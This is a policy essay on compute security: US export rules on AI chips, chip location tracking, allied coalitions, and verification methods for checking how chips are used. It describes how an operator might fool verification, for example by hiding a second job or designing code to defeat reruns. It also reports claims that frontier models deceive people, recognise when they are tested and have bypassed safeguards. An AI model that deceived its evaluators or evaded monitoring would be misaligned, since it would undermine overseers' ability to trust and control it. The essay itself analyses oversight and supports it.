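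An American company can normally ship AI chips to Britain or Japan without a licence. It needs one for three groups of countries that the US already restricted, and now also for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department considers chips sent to those five countries more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

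The rules also cover rented computing. The department had treated cloud computing as outside export law since 2009. A data centre in a third country could therefore rent American chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere, including Britain, if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

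"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Developers train leading models on far more chips than that. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

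The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Manchester bought 5,000 chips for British customers and a year later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it would need an American licence, even though the chips never left Manchester. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

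The department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, or lower a country's standing in the export control system. Congress imposed similar import restrictions on Toshiba Machine in 1988. An ally's ability to keep buying chips freely therefore depends much more on its customs officers and export investigators than on its scientists.

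The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's unenforced export classification for model weights. American export law now has detailed provisions for chips but no category for models, although the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a particular model by letter.

### Finding a chip after delivery

An export licence depends on the buyer's promises, and officials have few ways to check whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to do this. In mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

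Under the bill, the checks could be inspections, statements from companies or location signals. For a location signal, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a message from a server in London goes to the chip and back within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy.

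The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing from the company in writing. His account is believable, since timing a reply is a standard technique. It is harder to stop a smuggler from copying a chip's digital identity or answering on its behalf.

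The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require such checks for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill lists "periodic" inspections, which could give an operator time to move incriminating equipment off-site before auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and surprise inspections would be an easy improvement.

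Location signals would need little help from an allied government, but inspections would need a lot, because an American official has no right to enter a data centre in Leeds. Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent it remotely.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Allied governments have mostly discussed chip security outside their science agreements. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. By June 2026 its declaration had 24 signatories (Britain News, *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*, 2026), including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Norway, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement with the United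 States. Canada, one of Britain's closest partners in AI security, was not among the signatories.

Ten of the 24 signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on November 15, 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. These governments agreed to work together to protect sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, and critical infrastructure such as ports, communications systems and energy networks. The technology category is broad enough to cover model weights.

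They also proposed five working groups. One would cover the security and resilience of AI, another supply chains, and a third "safe harbours" and security hubs. The other two would cover policies that favour innovation and the use of AI by industry, so the coalition is partly meant to help sell and spread the technology.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the governments have not settled how to carry any of this out or who will pay. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but it is unclear how much of that money Congress has approved or the department has spent.

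The most concrete project is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. Shippers would attach digital proofs to their cargo, software would estimate the risk of each shipment, and trusted shipments would clear customs faster. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for it and gave applicants eight days in August, although the public listing gives the programme's estimated funding as zero. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the funding.

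Even a successful system in Panama would address only part of the problem. Customs officers might catch a crate of AI chips labelled as office computers, but they would not detect the resale of correctly declared chips six months later. To detect that, governments would need location checks or inspections at the data centre.

Signing the declaration did not give a country easier access to chips. On the day Singapore signed, the Commerce Department announced that chips for Singapore would need a licence. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also in one of the country groups for which chips need a licence. One argument for this is that the United States may want to cooperate most closely with the places where it expects smuggling. But the State Department convened the coalition and the Commerce Department issues the licences, so a working group could agree on excellent security standards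 for Singapore and still have no power to take it off the licensing list.

### Britain and Norway

On November 12, 2026, the British and Norwegian AI ministers, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing and security. They agreed to explore secure commercial hosting of "national compute assets and public workloads". The two countries may also try out chips and other AI hardware from either one.

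For example, a British public body might run its AI systems in a Norwegian data centre to use Norway's clean energy. It would want to know who could enter the building, whether Norwegian authorities could inspect the servers and what would happen to its data if the host went bankrupt. The statement sets no rules on these questions. It creates no legal obligations, and all work under it depends on each country's laws and available resources.

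The security part is more practical because it names the bodies that would do the work. AISI and AI Norway, a government body, are to share good practice on security and testing. For cybersecurity, they would work through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Norwegian National Security Authority. These agencies know much more about network security than a research council, so they are the right channel for advice on protecting model weights.

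The ministers tied the statement to existing partnerships on strategy, green industry and security, and did not mention a science agreement. Britain's coordinator is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name suggests the government has put science and trade in one ministry. Export licensing used to belong to the trade department, so scientists and export officials may now have the same minister. That should make coordination easier, but a science agreement does not give anyone the power to grant or refuse an export licence.

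### A treaty for American rockets on British soil

Britain and the United States have already written detailed rules for protecting sensitive American equipment in Britain. In June 2020 they concluded a Technology Safeguards Agreement for space launches. Satellite launch rockets have much in common with missiles, so the United States tightly controls their export. The agreement was meant to let American companies launch from Britain without exposing the technology.

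The preamble to the UK Government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020) mentions the 2017 science agreement as a framework for related opportunities. The two governments could have tried to protect the rockets with an implementing arrangement under the 2017 agreement, but they wrote a separate treaty, probably because they wanted binding rules on guards, inspections and customs that the science agreement doesn't contain.

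Before any equipment leaves the United States, the American company writes a Technology Transfer Control Plan with its British partners, describing the security measures for the launch, including in an emergency. Agencies of both governments must approve the plan before delivery. The equipment then travels in sealed containers. British officials receive a list of the contents but may open the containers only in circumstances that both sides have agreed on.

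The spaceport has two kinds of protected area. Britain alone decides where a "controlled area" is, and people with permission from either government, or from another government involved in the launch, may enter. Both governments decide where a "segregated area" is, and only people with American permission may enter. Americans issue the badges for it and control access 24 hours a day. A British technician entering it while the rocket is being prepared must have an American escort or special authorisation.

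American officials may inspect the equipment at any time. They intend to give notice, but they don't have to. They may also monitor both kinds of area by closed-circuit television. British authorities may still enter when their duties require it, under procedures the two governments agree on, so a safety inspector would still have some access.

Britain may not use the equipment or technical data for anything outside the licence, or pass them to anyone else without written American approval. It must also prevent countries outside the international missile control regime from supplying significant money, staff or technology to essential parts of the launch business, unless the United States agrees.

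The United States keeps its full power over export licences. If it thinks someone may have broken the rules, it can suspend or revoke a licence, but it must promptly tell Britain and explain why. After a revocation, Britain must allow the equipment to be returned to the United States and help if necessary. Diplomats handle disputes. Either government can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but the duties to protect information and return equipment continue afterwards.

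### An American cluster in Britain

Suppose an American company builds a cluster of 20,000 chips near Newcastle and stores the weights of its most capable model there. The two governments could adapt the launch agreement, making the server halls a segregated area and the rest of the site, including the power and cooling plant, a controlled area.

| Rule for launches | Equivalent for the cluster | How well it works |
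|---|---|---|
| Both governments approve a security plan before delivery | The plan covers who may enter and who may log in | Well |
| Only people with American permission enter the segregated area | Americans control the doors of the server halls | Well for security, awkward for British repair staff |
| American officials inspect and use cameras | They also check the records of who used the servers | Partly, because the records may reveal British customers' secrets |
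| Britain prevents use outside the licensed purpose | The operator checks every customer and large job | Poorly, because the purposes keep changing |
| Britain keeps out money and technology from countries outside the missile regime | Britain screens the site's investors and suppliers | Well |
| Equipment goes home if the US revokes the licence | The company ships the chips back and deletes the weights | Well for chips, badly for weights |

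The comparison fails most seriously over copying. Stealing a rocket engine removes it from its crate, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The launch agreement requires Britain to prevent unauthorised access "through any technical means", which would include hacking, but most of its tools are badges, escorts and sealed boxes. A treaty for the Newcastle cluster would need rules on encryption, how much data can leave the building and how many employees must approve an unusual transfer. Stolen weights could not be returned as hardware can, and it would be almost impossible to prove that every copy was gone.

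The launch agreement relies on American export licences, which the United States can grant on condition that a company writes a security plan. Chips for Britain normally need no licence, so the United States would have no licence to attach that condition to. It could create a new licence for very large clusters, which British buyers would dislike, or the two governments could ask the company to accept the rules by contract.

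A rocket also spends only a limited time at the spaceport, while the cluster would run for years and employ British technicians every day. Escorting them all would be expensive, and a permanent hall that only Americans could open would be harder to defend politically than a temporary one. If British hospitals rented part of the cluster, their data would need protection from American inspectors, but the launch agreement is almost entirely about protecting American technology.

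AISI might also be denied access. British authorities can enter a segregated area to carry out their functions, but AISI has no legal power over companies or their data centres. If Britain wanted AISI to inspect the cluster or run tests there, the treaty would have to name the institute.

Some of the launch agreement's terms would still improve on what Britain has now. The United States must use its "best efforts" to keep licences in place until a launch is complete, and must give reasons if it withdraws one. AISI had neither protection when it lost access to new American models in September 2026. Britain could reasonably ask for both, and for a year's notice of termination, in exchange for guarding an American cluster.

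### Shared research computers

Science agreements are more useful for computers that governments own than for those that companies own. A public laboratory can let foreign researchers use its machines without asking a company, as Fermilab does with its particle beam. The British and American fusion laboratories intend to explore linking their AI supercomputers, and the Technology Prosperity Deal includes plans for shared use of public computers.

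Linking two laboratories' machines makes security rules more important, because an intruder who gets into one machine may be able to reach the other. An implementing arrangement could require both laboratories to check users' identities in the same way, keep the same records of what users do and tell each other about a break-in within a day. The laboratories would also need to agree on which nationalities could use which software, because of American rules on deemed exports.

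A common application process would also help. A researcher in Bristol who wanted to test a safety method on 1,000 chips could apply once and use whichever machine was free. The laboratories would learn which rules researchers will accept before anyone tried them on a company, although the process would not itself protect commercial data centres.

### Research on checking how chips are used

Joint research on verification is probably the best contribution a science agreement could make to compute security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to study how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. The verification methods it describes are meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months, well above the new American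 export threshold.

An inspector has to check whether the operator used its chips as declared and whether it left anything out of the declaration, possibly even an entire data centre. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check, which they call layers. The layers would be largely independent, so someone who fooled one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
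|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Inspectors must trust the chip's design and supplier |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure things like power use, and inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for it | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
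| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a confidential programme | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Others can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer shows how such a check might work. An operator declares that its cluster spent 100 days training one model and hands over protected snapshots of the model from several stages. Inspectors choose a short stretch at random and repeat it on a computer that both sides trust. Starting from the same snapshot with the same data should produce nearly the same next snapshot. The inspectors then estimate how much computing the whole job needed and compare this with the power the cluster consumed. If the declared training accounts for only 80 days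 of power use, the operator has to explain the other 20.

When inspectors rerun an AI calculation, the result can differ slightly from the original, so they need to know how large a difference can arise without cheating. An operator might also waste computing power to hide a second job, or design code and data to fool the rerun. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around both the chip-based and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

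The technical layers of verification are useful to allies, even though allies don't need to treat each other as suspected cheats and Britain would hardly accept American spying. If a data centre in Singapore could prove that it was not renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies, the Commerce Department would have less reason to require a licence for every shipment there. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for checking how exported chips are used instead of banning sales to whole countries. The data centre's proof would have to cover who owns its customers as well as the computing, and no sensor can measure ownership.

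The tools also carry risks for the country that hosts the chips. A feature that lets inspectors monitor a chip might expose a company's model, and one that lets them switch it off would give whoever controls it great power over another country's hospitals or banks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Britain should insist on being one of those parties before it allows chips with a remote off switch on British soil.

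Baker and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes fund some of this research and take part in trials, and suggest that NIST could run a contest to break the proposed methods. AISI and CAISI could begin with two public clusters, one in each country. A British team would declare its jobs and secretly run an extra one, and an American team would try to find it with power meters and network taps. Then the teams would swap roles. Public laboratories own the machines, so the institutes would not need a developer's permission, and the science agreement already has rules on moving equipment and on who owns inventions.

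The arrangement would need a written provision letting the teams withhold successful ways of cheating, because the 2017 agreement makes results open by default. It would also need a budget, which CAISI could hardly provide from its own funds. Even if the methods worked, commercial data centres would have to agree to install them, unless a government made installation a condition of selling the chips.

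## Alternatives to building on science agreements

Governments that want more than a science agreement provides could build a joint laboratory like CERN, train frontier models together under American leadership, or form a wide coalition to set rules. A testing institute could also bypass other governments and sign contracts with AI companies.

### A CERN for AI

CERN's member countries share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and a "CERN for AI" would apply the same idea to AI research. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for one. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Building CERN for AI*, a detailed plan for a public institution that would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable and build advanced systems itself.

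The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and they would keep ultimate control. Some researchers would work in-house, where sensitive work is easier to protect. Others would stay in universities and companies and work on projects that the institution's programme directors chose. More countries could join later at a lower tier, without access to the most sensitive technology.

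CFG estimates the cost at €30-35 billion over the first three years, about a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget. The EU's existing programme of public AI computing centres is much smaller. CFG calculated that the programme's maximum of €400 million per centre would buy about 5,000 advanced chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

The best argument for a joint laboratory that builds its own models is that governments would own them. Testers from member countries could examine everything, including the weights, without needing permission from a company or the White House. But British hospitals would probably still use American models, and findings about the laboratory's own model might not apply to those.

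Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, agrees that research on AI risks needs an international body, because national bodies lack the money, expertise and independence. But Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics is an unusual science.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of their physicists had left for America and they needed to pool money for a large accelerator. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A similar laboratory for AI would have to keep some of its results secret, and armies would want them. Physicists also have to gather around one machine, whereas AI researchers can work from almost anywhere, and private companies already hold much of the data and computing power.

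Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts periodically agree on what the evidence shows. This would cost much less, and the UN now has something similar, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the panel's co-chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them. But a panel that reviews evidence still needs others to get access to the models and produce that evidence.

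Supporters of the CERN model can reply that the laboratory could hold pooled public computers instead of companies' models. Computers are much more like a particle accelerator because they are expensive, easy to share and simple for governments to own. A researcher in Estonia could use them to run safety experiments that no Estonian university could afford, on models with downloadable weights. CFG already expects the institution to earn some income by renting out computing capacity, and Frazier's own case for an international body relies on pooling scarce computing and data. This smaller version seems more realistic than a public rival to OpenAI, although it would not help AISI get an unreleased American model.

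### An allied partnership led by Washington

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and American AI companies train the most advanced models together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and gradually absorb the companies' separate projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

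The argument for a joint project depends on the cost of training. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would need tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. If only the richest companies and states could pay for this, the realistic choice would be between a corporate project, a national project and a joint one. Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than the alternatives.

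Belfield acknowledges that this case would be much weaker if more computing stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them with less computing or across many sites.

Companies would also need a reason to give up their own projects, and two of Belfield's other proposals could supply one. Governments could bar developers from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless they accepted oversight. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without properly certified AI regulation could not import such chips. These measures would give governments far more power over developers than any science agreement does, but Belfield expects building the institutions could take decades.

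The greater risk for allies is American control. British engineers at a joint site in Nevada could lose access to their own work, as British bomb scientists did in 1946, unless a treaty guaranteed that access and Congress did not change the law.

### The Call for Control

A wider coalition could include countries that have no frontier AI companies and no special relationship with Washington. On September 21, 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week, a group of leaders published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that have bypassed safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems.

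The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to "trusted evaluation". Finally, they ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

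The Finnish list has von der Leyen for the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the launch list. Half of the ten members of the international testing network were therefore missing. Other leaders can still add their names.

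The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as a demand for binding safety measures, but the appeal itself is not binding. It also directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies rather than at the legislatures that could require it. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised doubts about global rules that lack American or Chinese support. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

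The leaders' requests overlapped with what AI executives said they wanted. At a Security Council meeting two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI.

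The Call for Control has had no visible effect on access to models so far. Britain, which was not on the launch list, regained access through private lobbying. The Call may matter more as a list of governments willing to negotiate. Britain has since agreed to work on international AI governance with Norway, one of the signatories, in a joint statement the Cabinet Office published in November.

### Britain and the EU

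Britain could also work with the EU, which has legal powers over AI developers that AISI lacks. British and EU leaders met in Brussels on November 20, 2026, and issued the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). They plan to launch a "digital partnership" in 2027. *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the partnership could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure communications, but that its structure is not settled. The leaders also want to protect their "regulatory autonomy", so Britain probably won't have to copy the EU's AI Act.

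The partnership would be most useful if it included the confidentiality arrangement that the AI Act requires before the Commission can share companies' secrets with a foreign regulator. If a developer then told the Commission that its model had disrupted a Dutch power grid, the Commission could share the technical details with British officials, as long as Britain had named a regulator to receive them.

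Negotiating AI safety as part of a broader UK-EU package may take a while. Rutter's *UK-EU Reset* contrasts the UK-EU summit with a much warmer one the EU held with Canada less than a month before. Canada and the EU had little concrete to settle, whereas Britain and the EU are repairing an old relationship. If AI safety becomes one item in a large package, a dispute over another item could delay it, as the Northern Ireland dispute delayed Britain's association with Horizon Europe.

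### Contracts with the companies

AISI could ask each developer it already works with to sign a contract guaranteeing access to every major model, for example ten working days before release and with safeguards turned off. The argument for this is that only the developer can provide the model, and a court can enforce a contract against the developer that signed it.

A company would want an exception for orders from its own government, since no sensible company would promise to break American law. AISI should accept that exception but limit it to legally binding orders. In September 2026 the White House only made a request, so a developer with such a contract would still have had to give AISI its model. The US government could then have issued a formal order, like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but it would have had to name a legal basis, which the company or its customers could challenge.

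It is less clear why a developer would sign a contract. AISI can offer skilled testing and early warning of weaknesses, but developers already get these without promising anything. In return for signing, they might ask for a veto over publication, which would make AISI's findings much less credible. Smaller institutes have less to offer, so OpenAI might accept a contract from Britain but not from Kenya.

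### Which research is safe to share

All of these designs require governments to decide what to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this decision for rivals such as the US and China. Joint safety research could make AI systems more capable everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

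Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work) may suit rivals best. By contrast, tests of whether a model can help build weapons may reveal sensitive facts about the weapons. The US set a good precedent for sharing a narrow safety technique in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

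This ranking only partly applies to allies. Britain is unlikely to sabotage software it shares with the US, and the two governments already have a system for exchanging secrets. They can therefore share weapons tests that the US could never show China, and these are probably the most valuable tests to share. Spies are still a danger, so the institutes should limit who sees the questions.

An alliance does less to reduce the other risks. A technique that makes models both safer and more capable will spread once somebody publishes or steals it, whoever helped develop it. Allies also compete commercially, which may make them reluctant to share it.

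Verification is less urgent between allies, but it would still be worth testing on their public computing clusters. If British and American teams couldn't detect each other's violations, neither government should rely on the same method in China. Bucknall and colleagues looked at the risks of sharing each kind of research but did not try to measure the benefits, so the safest subject to share may not be the most useful.

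### How the designs compare

The table gives rough judgements, and those on the designs that don't exist yet are the least certain.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Hold over companies | Resistance to political quarrels | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement under a science agreement | Months, or 28 months for the neutrino project | Good for trade secrets; classified work needs another agreement | None, unless a company signs a contract | Fair, because shared secrets stay protected, but access can stop at once | By invitation |
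| CERN for AI | Years | Difficult with many member countries | None over outside developers | Fair for EU members, weaker for Britain | Good for those that can pay |
| US-led partnership | Years or decades | Strong, at guarded sites | Strong once companies join | Poor if Washington can exclude its partners | Allies only |
| Wider coalition | Days for a statement, years for an institution | Poor | Weak until members pass laws | Good, since most members can carry on if one leaves | Best |
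| EU-UK digital partnership | 2027 at the earliest | Good, if it includes a confidentiality arrangement | Through EU law | Poor if it depends on a wider package | Good within the EU |
| Contracts with companies | Months, if the company is willing | Good | Strong over companies that sign | Good against a request, poor against a legal order | Poor |

The designs with the most power over companies tend to include the fewest countries, because a small group that controls chips or models can set conditions for developers. A large group has to agree on wording that every member will accept. The EU is a partial exception because its 27 members have already agreed to make AI law together.

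Contracts and science agreements are more compatible than the table suggests. A contract could oblige a developer to give AISI its model, while an arrangement between the two institutes could protect the information they exchange about it. Britain could try both within a year or so without giving up on a larger institution.

### The countries left out

The strongest objection to bilateral deals is that most countries don't have one. Suppose AISI and CAISI find that an AI agent steals passwords, and hospitals in Leeds and Nairobi both use it. Under a purely bilateral arrangement, British officials would get the warning, but Kenyan officials might have to learn of it from the news. Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the Call for Control, which asks for trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya's AI institute has written tests for the international network, so it could make good use of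 such a warning.

Defenders of bilateral deals can reply that two governments can start quickly and others can join later. Britain is already building such links. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia under which the two countries' institutes will track frontier models' abilities in cyber-attack and defence (ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026)). It has also agreed to work with Germany on research, testing and international standards (Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*), and has renewed its partnership with Canada.

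Connecting these links would take deliberate work. If every pair among the ten members of the testing network signed its own arrangement, there would be 45 arrangements, probably with different secrecy rules. AISI might then hold an American finding that it could not pass to Australia without American consent. The three-way memorandum between the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators is a precedent, but the British and American regulators already had decades of practice when it was signed.

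AISI and CAISI could make it easier for others to join later by using standard wording from the start. They could agree in advance that either may forward an urgent warning, with any trade secrets removed, to any government whose people are at risk. They could also invite Kenyan or Singaporean testers to a joint project under the 2017 agreement. Because guests normally pay their own expenses, Kenya might benefit more from a fund for travel and computing time than from the invitation.
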